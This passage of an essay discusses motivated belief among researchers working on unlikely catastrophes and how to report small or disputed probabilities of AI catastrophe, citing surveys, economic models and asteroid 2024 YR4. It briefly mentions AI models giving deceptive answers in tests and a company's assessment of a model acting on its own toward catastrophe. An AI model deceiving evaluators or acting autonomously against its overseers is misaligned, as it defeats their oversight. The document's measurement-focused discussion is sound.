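A person can have good reasons to work on an unlikely danger and still find the work hard to do. An astronomer who searches for large asteroids finds nothing dangerous on almost every night of her career. An AI safety researcher may spend a year on a method that no company adopts, against a danger she thinks will probably never arrive. Either might find it easier to keep going if she believed the danger was greater, or her work more important, than the evidence supports.

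### How an inflated belief could help

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Bénabou and Tirole worked out when such a belief would be useful. Their model starts from the common weakness of giving extra weight to the present.

Suppose a project would be worth 100 units if it succeeded, has a 10 percent chance of success and will take 8 units of effort next month. Its expected value is 10, so a researcher planning ahead thinks it worth doing. When next month comes, the effort is immediate but the reward is still in the future, and she discounts future rewards by 30 percent. The project now feels worth only 7, so she quits. It seemed worthwhile when she was planning because the effort and the reward were both in the future, and she discounted them equally.

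If she believed the chance was 12 percent, the project would feel worth 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, and she would do the work. In the model, the ideal false belief is the true chance divided by the weight she gives to the future, which here is 10 / 0.7, or about 14 percent. Overestimating the chance then offsets her undervaluing of the future, so she works whenever the project is worth the effort.

This depends on whether her belief keeps following the evidence. The table shows how much the project feels worth to her when she has to put in the 8 units of effort.

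| True chance | Worth doing? | Accurate belief | True chance divided by 0.7 | Fixed belief of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | No | 4.2: quits | 6: quits | 8.4: works |
| 10% | Yes | 7: quits | 10: works | 8.4: works |
| 15% | Yes | 10.5: works | 15: works | 8.4: works |

A researcher who tells herself "12 percent" whatever happens will keep working on a project that takes 8 in effort and is worth 6. One who inflates every chance in proportion avoids that mistake, but when planning ahead she sees the 6 percent project as a 9 percent one, so she starts it and then quits when it is time to do the work. She wastes her preparation and may have turned down something better.

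Any belief that raises the apparent return on effort can motivate people in this way. For someone who works on a catastrophe, the return is p × r × L, so overestimating the danger (p) motivates her just as much as overestimating her own contribution (r). Bénabou and Tirole describe a similar case, a smoker who benefits from believing that the health risks are high because the fear offsets the immediate pleasure. But a researcher who overestimates r will choose the wrong projects, while one who overestimates p will also mislead everyone who asks her how likely the catastrophe is.

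More alarm doesn't always produce more effort either, since people who raise their estimate of p often lower their estimate of r as well.

### What self-deception costs

In the model, a researcher can sometimes do better by not finding out how good her chances are. Suppose her chance of success is equally likely to be 9 or 15 percent, so she puts it at 12. Without learning which it is, she does the work and gains an average of 12 − 8 = 4 units. If she finds out, she gives up in the 9 percent case, because the project feels worth only 6.3, and gains nothing. In the 15 percent case she does the work and gains 7. Her average gain is then 3.5 units, half a unit less than if she hadn't found out.

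But suppose the two possibilities are 4 and 20 percent. If she doesn't find out which is true, she still gains 4 on average. If she does, she can drop the project at 4 percent and gain 12 at 20 percent, for an average of 6. Ignorance helps only if the bad news would make her abandon a project that is still worth doing. If she is already too discouraged to work, finding out can only help, because she would otherwise do nothing. A researcher who is about to quit therefore has good reason to ask the engineers who might use her results whether they would.

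People often use less obvious ways to avoid learning how capable they are. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which people with fragile confidence chose to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test, so that a poor score would be little evidence of low ability. Others set goals so ambitious that they are almost sure to fail. A researcher could do the same by taking on a problem so large that nobody could blame her for not solving it.

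Bénabou and Tirole assume that people forget or avoid bad news, since people can't simply choose what to believe. But someone who knows she does this can't trust her good news. Suppose her chance of success is 4 percent when she has received bad news and 20 percent when she hasn't, and the two cases are equally common. If she forgets all bad news, she learns nothing from remembering none, and she should put her chance at 12 percent. A task that takes 10 units of effort will then feel worth 8.4, and she will give it up even when she never received bad news and the task was worth 20.

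Bénabou and Tirole find that self-deception can help people on average if their tasks are very hard and their willpower is weak. It does more harm than good if the tasks are only moderately hard and the bias toward the present is mild. In one version of their model, where a task is equally likely to have any level of difficulty up to some maximum, being honest with oneself is always better. People may deceive themselves even then, because they can be stuck in a habit of denial that they would be better off without.

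Charles Darwin had a rule against this habit, which Bénabou and Tirole quote at the start of their paper. Whenever he came across a fact that went against his results, he wrote it down at once, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones.

### Deliberate illusions and honest long shots

In his essay *Dark Arts of Rationality*, Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, recommends three productivity methods that seem irrational. One is changing one's terminal goals, which means coming to want something for its own sake because wanting it helps with something else. This doesn't require a false belief. A researcher who learns to love mathematics, for example, may work harder on safety without changing her mind about any fact. The other two methods are willful inconsistency and intentional compartmentalization, which keeps a useful belief apart from the rest of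 what a person knows. These are more dangerous, because people can't correct a belief they have shut off from the evidence.

Soares later disowned the essay. In a note at the top, he says he wasn't skilled enough at the time to separate the good in these methods from the bad, and that people can get all the benefits without compromising their beliefs.

Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host, argues for doing without illusions in her 2021 book about scout mindset. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Julia Galef* quotes her definition of it as "the motivation to see things as they are, not as you wish they were." She rejects the idea that people need overconfidence to attempt anything difficult, which a summary of one of her interviews, *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)*, calls the self-belief model. She proposes drawing motivation from expected value instead, at least where the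 prize is large and failure is tolerable.

According to one reader's notes, Julia Galef's examples in *The Scout Mindset* include Elon Musk, who gave SpaceX and Tesla each about a 10 percent chance of success, and Jeff Bezos, who told investors that Amazon had a 30 percent chance. Another reader, Boris Smus, records her argument that lying to oneself works like lying to others, in that one lie leads to more and the costs may come much later and in unexpected places.

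The founders are weaker evidence than they seem. Tech.co's *One Simple Trick Elon Musk Uses to Predict the Unprecedented* describes his habit of giving 50-50 odds on things nobody has done before, so his numbers may be imprecise. Survivorship bias is also a problem, as in the ulcer case, since people know Musk's and Bezos's estimates of their chances only because they succeeded. Few writers ask founders who failed what odds they had in mind, and perhaps most of those founders were realists too.

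Musk's own figures also imply that he had only about a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding with both companies, if the two were independent. He was either very lucky or too pessimistic, and if he was too pessimistic, he isn't an example of someone who estimated his odds accurately. But the founders do show that a person can work hard for years on something they expect to fail.

Unlike most people who work on unlikely catastrophes, they stood to become extremely rich, and they would find out fairly soon whether their companies had survived. A researcher with a 1 in 10 million chance of averting a catastrophe will probably never learn whether she made any difference.

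An expected-value argument doesn't solve the problem in Bénabou and Tirole's model either. The researcher already knows that the bet is good, and reminding her may not change how the bet feels when she has to do the work.

### Grit and resolve

People with plenty of willpower may still give up on a difficult goal. *Grit* (Morton and Paul, 2019) argues that people often quit because setbacks have convinced them that they won't succeed. Grit, the capacity to persevere, therefore depends partly on how a person responds to evidence.

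Morton and Paul think a person may reasonably need more evidence to change her mind after she commits to a goal than before. A student choosing between English, physics and political science can rule out English after one disastrous paper, but once she has chosen physics, a single failed exam shouldn't convince her that she can't do it. The evidence about a distant goal is usually inconclusive, so reasonable people can differ over how much of it should change their minds. The student may adopt whichever reasonable standard protects her from giving up too soon.

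This doesn't allow her to ignore the exam. She should change how she studies, and if she keeps failing, she should eventually lower her expectations sharply. Commitment also has no effect on evidence she already had. An adult who has often tried and failed to run a mile in ten minutes can't reasonably expect to become a world-class runner, even if she commits herself to it.

In an earlier book, which Morton and Paul discuss, the philosopher Berislav Marušić argued that if something is up to you and you sincerely resolve to do it, you should believe that you will. Many people who resolve to run a marathon never finish one, or even start. Marušić thinks you should treat this as a reason to train hard, not as a basis for predicting that you will fail. Morton and Paul reply that hard goals are rarely up to us in the required sense. A student can turn down a good job and move across the country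 for a doctorate while being quite unsure that she will finish. Her commitment is sincere, and it requires only that she believe success is possible.

*No Grit without Freedom* (Marušić 2022) compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. Even if their odds are similar, her persistence seems rational and his doesn't. Marušić thinks this is because her success is partly up to her. She can improve a rejected paper, but the gambler can do nothing to improve his luck.

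He also thinks Morton and Paul's account has an odd consequence. If commitment affects only how people treat new evidence, those who looked into a project carefully beforehand have less room for grit than those who rushed into it. A gritty student would also have no good answer if a guidance counselor asked why she expected to succeed where so many had failed, because she could hardly reply that the belief is useful.

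Neither side gives a researcher any reason to exaggerate the danger. An astronomer can't affect whether an asteroid is on its way, but she can resolve to finish tonight's search and believe that she will. An AI researcher can resolve to finish her experiments, and she can make her method cheaper if a company finds it too expensive. But she mostly has to predict whether the company will then adopt it, and for that she should use the same odds as anyone else.

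Morton and Paul's account creates another problem for someone who uses numerical estimates. Suppose a series of setbacks should lower her estimate of success from 10 percent to 9, then 8, then 7. If she stays at 10 until the evidence is overwhelming, her estimate will be wrong for much of that time. She can get the same protection against quitting too early by changing her estimate freely but deciding only once a year whether to quit. Fleisher's bonus for persistence works similarly, because it changes what she does without changing her credence.

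Grit also suits some people better than others. Morton and Paul point out that a student with little money who stays in a course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he should take early warnings more seriously than a richer student should. The same goes for a young researcher on a one-year grant.

### Evidence on confidence and performance

Studies of self-esteem give some support to both sides. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1995 review by Leary and Downs, who found that people with high self-esteem do better after an initial failure and are more likely to persevere. They may also waste effort on unsolvable problems and take unrealistic risks when something threatens their self-esteem.

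Angela Duckworth and other psychologists have found that people who score high on measures of grit are more likely to get through the grueling first summer at West Point, the US military academy, and do better at Ivy League universities and in the National Spelling Bee. Morton and Paul mention a later review of many such studies that gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect. In any case, these studies are about perseverance, and a person can persevere with an accurate idea of her chances.

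Men usually do better than women on certain tests of spatial reasoning, but the difference effectively disappeared when Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker required everyone to answer every question, so that nobody could skip one for lack of confidence. This suggests that low confidence had hurt people's scores by making them give up, and that a simple rule could have the same effect as confidence. A test that lasts a few minutes is very different from a career, but the result at least makes it plausible that a deadline or a fixed routine can replace an inflated belief.

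### Other reasons to keep working

In the worked example, when the time comes to do the work, the project's benefit feels like 7 units and the effort like 8. A false belief could close that gap, but so could anything that makes the work itself slightly more rewarding. If the researcher enjoys the problem enough for a day's work to be worth 1.5 units to her, the total benefit is 8.5 and she carries on. She can do this with an accurate estimate of her chances and of the danger.

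The simplest source of such a reward is interest in the problem. An astronomer may enjoy learning how asteroids form, and an AI researcher may want to know what goes on inside a model whether or not it will ever be dangerous. But the most interesting problem isn't always the most useful one. A researcher who relies on curiosity should check now and then that her project would still have a reasonable r if it bored her.

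Short-term milestones provide some of the reward sooner. A five-year project can consist of month-long experiments that each give a clear answer. A researcher can want to know how an experiment turns out without believing that it will prevent a catastrophe. But she may start to choose experiments because they are easy to finish, so it helps if someone else reviews the plan.

Colleagues can make the work more pleasant and quitting harder. Marušić suggests that grit is easier in a community that shares one's outlook. But shared worry can also raise a member's estimate of the danger, so the most useful colleagues value the work and feel free to disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. Bénabou and Tirole add that friends and therapists can remind people of facts they would prefer to forget. A colleague can do the same by pointing out that the last two projects failed.

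Some people rely on personal rules, such as writing every morning before they read any email. *Willpower and personal rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) explains how these can work. People judge their own willpower by what they have done in the past, so someone who breaks the rule today has less reason to expect to keep it tomorrow. Each morning's work therefore matters beyond its results. But the rule can become too rigid, and the paper lists workaholism among the possible results. Someone who thinks the fate of the world is at stake may find it especially hard to take a weekend off.

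Hope may also help people persevere. According to PhilArchive's summary of *Hope as a Source of Grit*, the philosopher Catherine Rioux argues that people can persevere because they hope to bring something about by their own efforts, which keeps their attention on the good outcome and leads them to give it extra weight in their decisions. Morton and Paul are skeptical. They compare planning a life around success while believing it very unlikely to climbing a ladder that you believe is broken. They allow that it might make sense for someone who values success far more than anything else she could do. Many people who work on catastrophes would say that this describes them, but that justification brings back the difficulties of betting on tiny probabilities.

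A researcher can also take pride in having made a good bet. Suppose 100 teams each guard against a different danger, and each danger independently has a 1 percent chance of being real. There is about a 63 percent chance that at least one is real, though nobody knows in advance which. The other teams will have spent years on something that never happened, but they made the same good decision as any team that was needed. This pride is justified only if the bet was good, so it depends on having estimated p and r with some care.

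### Why a 1 percent risk is hard to feel

A 1 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than in almost any war. But the catastrophe will either kill everyone or not happen at all. A person can picture an empty planet or ordinary life going on, but neither image conveys a 1 percent chance, so she is likely to feel almost nothing or to feel as though the catastrophe were coming. Both images stay the same if her estimate rises to 2 percent, even though the expected benefit of her work doubles.

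Experience does little to keep a researcher motivated. If the risk is 1 percent over a century, spread evenly, she has about a 99.6 percent chance of getting through a 40-year career without seeing the catastrophe. Each quiet year may make her feel that she is wasting her time, even though she predicted that a quiet year was very likely.

Trying to feel the risk more strongly is a doubtful remedy. A researcher who often imagines the catastrophe may work harder for a while, but vivid images can make an event seem more likely, and then her motivation again depends on an inflated belief. Airline pilots go through a checklist before every flight, although by Price's figures only about one flight in 10 million ends in a serious accident. They don't have to be frightened to do it properly, because it is part of the job and other people in the cockpit would notice if they skipped it.

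## Stating a small or disputed probability to others

Even a researcher with an accurate credence has to decide how to answer when a journalist asks her how likely an AI catastrophe is: which event to talk about and over what period, whether to allow for other people's opinions, what conditions to attach, and whether to use a number at all. Each decision can change her answer severalfold, even if she believes everything she says.

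### Which event, and by when

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the general version of the question, which was how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answer, with no time period specified, was 5 percent. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 AI models.

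In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also asked how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. The narrower question may have drawn higher answers because it gave people a specific story to imagine.

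A third version kept the general wording but asked only about the next 100 years. The median answer was again 5 percent, though IFLScience, which reports the figure, calls it the mean. The mean for the general question was 16.2 percent, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. A journalist could therefore use the same answers to report that AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent or at 16 percent.

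AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. A Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a median of 10 percent for the general question, twice the 2023 figure. The mean rose much less, to 18.3 percent. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when fairly few people change their answers. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 invited researchers replied, and the sample probably included too few from the leading AI companies.

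Wording affects other forecasts about AI even more. The same respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The gap was wider in the 2023 survey, at more than 69 years according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

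Some surveys cover much milder events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, and a "catastrophic" outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used an even lower threshold for deaths.

| Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or similar disempowerment (AI Impacts, 2024 answers) | None given | Median 10% |
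| More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost, for example (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | 2025 to 2030 | Above 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (Forecasting Research Institute) | By the end of 2050 | Median 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters |

A headline could describe all three as the chance of an AI catastrophe. But if everyone's death is a loss of $16 quadrillion, as in the break-even example, that loss is 160,000 times as large as a loss of $100 billion.

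The period matters just as much. Spread evenly, a 10 percent risk is about 0.1 percent a year over a century and about 1 percent a year over a decade. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the article, but the summary at the top gives the period as "this decade," which shortens it from ten years to about four. Other figures reach the public with no period. For example, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 50 percent by Geoffrey Irving, a former Google DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, without giving one.

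If a researcher says only that her p(doom) is 2 percent, her listeners have to guess which event she means and over what period. She can avoid most of this trouble with a slightly longer sentence, such as "I think there's about a 2 percent chance that AI kills most people by 2100."

### Her own analysis or her overall view

A person's independent impression is what she would think from her own reasoning alone. Her all-things-considered credence also gives weight to what others think. Imagine a researcher whose own analysis points to a 30 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, while four colleagues she considers equally capable have each arrived at 2.5 percent. If she gives all five analyses the same weight, her all-things-considered credence is

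(30% + 4 × 2.5%) / 5 = 8%.

A researcher can truthfully tell one person that her own analysis suggests a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe and tell another that she thinks the chance is 8 percent. If the two compare notes and she hasn't explained the difference, they may conclude that she exaggerated to one of them or played down the danger to the other.

The 8 percent is the right figure for decisions, so she should use it to choose her own work and give it to an official who asks how likely the catastrophe is. The 30 percent is more useful to someone combining several experts' analyses. If all five researchers average their figures and then each report 8 percent, an outsider will think that five people reached the same conclusion independently, and will never learn that one of them may have found an argument the others missed.

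Equal weights aren't always appropriate. If the four colleagues took their figure from the same forecast, they provide much less evidence than four separate analyses would. If she has studied the question for years and they have spent an afternoon on it, she can reasonably stay closer to 30 percent. She still shouldn't ignore them just because she finds her argument convincing, since they presumably find theirs convincing too.

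The AI Impacts question asks what probability respondents "put on" the outcome but doesn't specify which kind of figure to give, so two researchers with identical opinions could have answered 30% and 8%.

### Probabilities that depend on a condition

A researcher may think that advanced AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and that if it does, there is a 20 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe. If there is no such risk without advanced AI, her unconditional probability is

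0.5 × 20% = 10%.

At a conference on advanced AI, she might say 20 percent, her estimate if advanced AI arrives, because everyone there assumes it will. A newspaper reader would take that figure as her overall forecast and believe the danger is twice as likely as she thinks it is.

Conditions about what people will do are easier to overlook. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with him might also think such measures have a 40 percent chance of happening and would cut the risk to 20 percent. That person's unconditional figure would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50 percent.

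An official deciding whether to regulate needs the conditional figures, because they show how much difference the decision would make. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks if AI development continued as usual, but for only five with practical countermeasures. An unconditional forecast hides this difference. It can also mislead officials, since a forecaster may give a low number only because she expects them to act, and they may then take it as a reason to do nothing.

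Even one word can introduce a condition. Before a public event at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question that included the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis. The mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives possible reasons including the added word, a self-selected audience and more than two years of progress in AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference the added word caused.

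### Numbers and ranges

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate." International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. The two remarks are compatible, because a person can judge how likely something is even when nobody can measure its probability. But a listener who hears only the number may assume that someone calculated it.

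A range can be just as unclear as a single figure, though it seems more modest. "Between 1 and 10 percent" might mean that the speaker's own estimate would probably stay within that range after another year of thought, or that her colleagues' estimates fall within it. A range also doesn't give listeners the single figure they need to calculate expected value.

One of the researchers in the section on tiny probabilities thought there was a 90 percent chance that the risk was 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it was 30 percent. If she reports "0.1 to 30 percent," her listeners learn almost nothing. She would do better to say "About 3 percent, almost entirely because there's a one in ten chance that the problem is much harder than I think." Her listeners would then know her overall estimate and what could change it.

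Some speakers give only a minimum. Hubinger said "greater than 10%," and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, a figure he considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Someone with a credence of 11 percent and someone with a credence of 90 percent could both truthfully say this. Listeners tend to drop the qualifier, as a Los Angeles Times headline did when it turned Hubinger's minimum into "a 10% chance."

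### Words instead of numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who led the group, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how an official asked him what this meant. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

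Agreeing on what probability phrases mean only partly prevents misunderstanding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as at least 90 percent and "very unlikely" as at most 10 percent. In a 2009 study, the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por found that people reading sentences from IPCC reports interpreted these phrases as much closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Readers did better when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very unlikely (less than 10 percent)."

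The wording of a probability can also influence a listener's decision. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a medical treatment to some people as having "some possibility" of helping and to others as "quite uncertain" to help. People understood both phrases to mean roughly a 30 percent chance. Most of those who read the first phrase would have recommended the treatment, compared with only about a third of those who read the second. Similarly, a speaker who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent can truthfully say either "there is a small chance of an AI catastrophe," which draws attention to the catastrophe, or "an AI catastrophe is unlikely," which draws attention to the probable good outcome.

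Calling a probability "nonzero" can make it sound very small. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a philosophical objection may lower the probability of an AI catastrophe but leaves it above zero. He adds in a footnote that he is wary of such statements for this reason, and that his own figure is around 10 percent over the next 100 years. Listeners expect a speaker to say the most informative thing she can, so when she says only that the chance isn't zero, they conclude that she couldn't make a stronger claim.

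"Meaningful risk" has the opposite effect. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, used the phrase for a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The phrase implies that the risk is large enough to affect what people should do. With stakes this high, a 1 percent risk could be large enough, but many listeners will imagine a far higher figure.

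AI companies also use phrases instead of numbers when they report on risks from their own products. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible." One reader might take this to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. For a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, the first reading implies 80 million expected deaths and the second 80,000. A company that can't defend a precise figure could publish the range of probabilities it means by a phrase, as the IPCC does, and keep that meaning the same for every model so that readers could see whether the risk was rising.

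### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers use the Torino scale, adopted in 1999, to put the risk of an asteroid impact into standard words. It rates a possible impact from 0 to 10 by its probability and the damage it would do. Level 0 means no hazard, level 1 is routine, and levels 8 to 10 mean a collision is certain. Astronomers originally described levels 2 to 4 as "events meriting concern," but in 2005 they changed this to "meriting attention by astronomers" because the old wording had alarmed people about objects that would almost certainly miss.

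A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. It is about 60 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city. Within weeks, NASA calculated that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032.

| Date in 2025 | NASA's estimated chance of impact in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late January | Just over 1% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 19 | 1.5% |
| February 20 | 0.28% |
| February 24 | 0.004% |

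The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale when its chance of hitting Earth passed 1 percent, and its rating returned to 0 when that chance fell sharply. In mid-2025, NASA still put the chance of it hitting the Moon at about 4 percent. NASA ruled that out too after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026.

The estimated chance of an impact usually rises for a while even when an asteroid is going to miss, though to a newspaper reader the rise from 1 to 3 percent looked like a growing danger. Early observations leave a long, thin zone where the asteroid could be on the day of the encounter. If every place in the zone is equally likely, the chance of an impact is roughly Earth's width divided by the zone's length. Earth is about 12,800 kilometers wide, so a zone 1,280,000 kilometers long gives a 1 percent chance. If new observations cut the zone to 427,000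 kilometers and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3 percent because Earth fills more of the zone. Once the zone shrinks so far that Earth is outside it, the chance falls to almost nothing.

The first estimate of 1 percent wasn't a mistake. Before the new observations, there was a one in three chance that Earth would be in the remaining third of the zone, which would raise the probability of impact to 3 percent, and a two in three chance that it wouldn't, which would lower it to zero. The weighted average of these is 1 percent. An astronomer couldn't have known that the number would rise, but she could have warned people that it might, and that a rise to 3 percent would still leave a 97 percent chance of a miss.

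The definition of level 3 includes a warning of this kind: new observations will most likely lead to a rating of 0, and the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. This is more helpful than a bare probability because people learn what to expect next and what to do meanwhile. But the scale is coarse. An asteroid of this size would stay at level 3 whether its chance of hitting Earth was 3 percent or 60 percent, so the rating is useful only alongside the probability.

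No such scale exists for AI, and it would be hard to make one. Astronomers can predict that a few more weeks of observation will probably settle an asteroid's path. AI researchers don't know what evidence would settle their disagreement or when it will arrive. A rise in a researcher's p(doom) from 1 to 3 percent therefore has no standard explanation, and she has to say what changed her mind.

### Reporting a probability or accepting a conclusion

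Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a scientist's job ends when she has reported the probability. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

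Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave others to decide what to do about it. One hypothesis can affect many decisions, and a mistake can do more harm in some than in others. In 2025, a 3.1 percent chance that an asteroid would hit Earth in 2032 was a good reason to give it more telescope time, but would have been a bad reason to evacuate a city. Astronomers would have been little help with either decision if they had announced only that they "accepted" or "rejected" the hypothesis that it would hit.

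The latest AI Impacts survey illustrates Jeffrey's point. About half of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. But when AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. People can't decide which policy to support from a probability alone, and a researcher who says "the risk is unacceptable" has added her own opinion about what risks are worth taking.

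Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, and argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 3 percent has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 3 percent. This isn't quite right, since people can have credences without accepting anything about them. But a scientist who publishes a figure has to decide when she has checked it enough, and the consequences of a mistake should affect that decision.

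Heather Douglas, the philosopher whose emergency-room comparison Price borrowed, finds such judgments much earlier in the research. In one of her examples, groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats fed dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumors because some cases were borderline. Counting a borderline case as a tumor risks causing unnecessary regulation, while leaving it out risks letting people be poisoned. Any probability calculated from the tumor counts already reflects these choices.

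AI researchers face the same difficulty. When a model gives a false answer in a test, they may have to decide whether to record it as deception or confusion. The choice affects the rate of deception they publish, and therefore the risk estimates of everyone who relies on that rate. Jeffrey could reply that they should report a probability for each doubtful case, but nobody can do so for every small decision in a long experiment.

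Douglas thinks values may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, but may never replace evidence, even for a good cause. The seriousness of an AI catastrophe is therefore a reason to investigate a 1 percent risk carefully and to speak about it before the evidence is conclusive, but not to call it a 10 percent risk.

Asteroid warnings combine the two approaches fairly well. NASA publishes its calculated probabilities for anyone to use, as Jeffrey would want. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, alerts governments when an object more than 10 meters wide has more than a 1 percent chance of impact. That threshold is a value judgment, but the network chose it in advance, so nobody can accuse it of tailoring the threshold to a particular asteroid.

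### Why scientific papers follow a looser rule

Researchers often publish conclusions with much more confidence than they have in them. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) defends this practice. Dang and Bright imagine a scientist, Zahra, whose careful experiments support a new hypothesis. She knows that the rest of the literature points the other way, and she doesn't fully believe the hypothesis, but she argues for it in a leading journal. Later research proves it false. Dang and Bright think she did what a scientist should do.

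Their historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. Between 1907 and 1912 he argued in a series of articles that X-rays and gamma rays were made of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. The evidence as a whole favored a rival wave theory, and an experiment in 1912 showed that Bragg was wrong. His public dispute with Charles Barkla was still useful. The two men got different results partly because they used X-rays of different energies, which taught physicists that the way X-rays are produced affects their energy.

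In 1910 Bragg wrote to a colleague that his theory seemed to be the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more." Dang and Bright take this as a sign that he didn't believe the theory. The letter shows only that he held it tentatively, but that is enough for their argument, because his articles sounded more confident than he was.

Their argument doesn't depend on Bragg. When scientists divide their work among rival approaches, they will publish contradictory conclusions, most of which must be false. A well-informed scientist also knows that new claims in difficult fields usually turn out to be wrong, so she can't have much confidence in her own. If journals required authors to believe their conclusions, they would favor people who don't know this or think they are exceptions.

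Dang and Bright suggest a different rule. An author should be able to say that her conclusion would be justified if her only evidence were her own properly conducted study and the earlier work her field expects her to consult. Under this rule, a paper's conclusion is rather like an independent impression, because it leaves out some of what the author knows.

They don't extend this permission to advice for the public or for policymakers, such as the IPCC's reports. Their own argument suggests why. A false claim in a journal can do good because other specialists will test it, and the field has years to correct the mistake. But an official may have to decide this year whether to restrict a technology. She can't repeat the experiments, and she often can't tell whether a paper represents its field or disagrees with it. If Zahra sent her paper to a minister without comment, he would think the evidence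 favored her hypothesis, though she knows it doesn't.

So if the minister asks Zahra for advice, she should give her all-things-considered credence and tell him that most of her colleagues disagree with her. She doesn't have to withdraw the paper or apologize for it. A researcher who expects journalists to read her paper can also include her credence there.

### Joint statements

People who disagree about the probability can still make a public statement together. In 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can both sign it sincerely if they think the danger deserves that priority.

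A reader can infer from a signature only that the signer thinks the danger is likely enough to be a priority. A long list of signatures is good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but little evidence of how likely they think it is. Journalists may also attribute the highest estimate of any well-known signer to all the others. A signer who objects to this can publish her own estimate when she signs.

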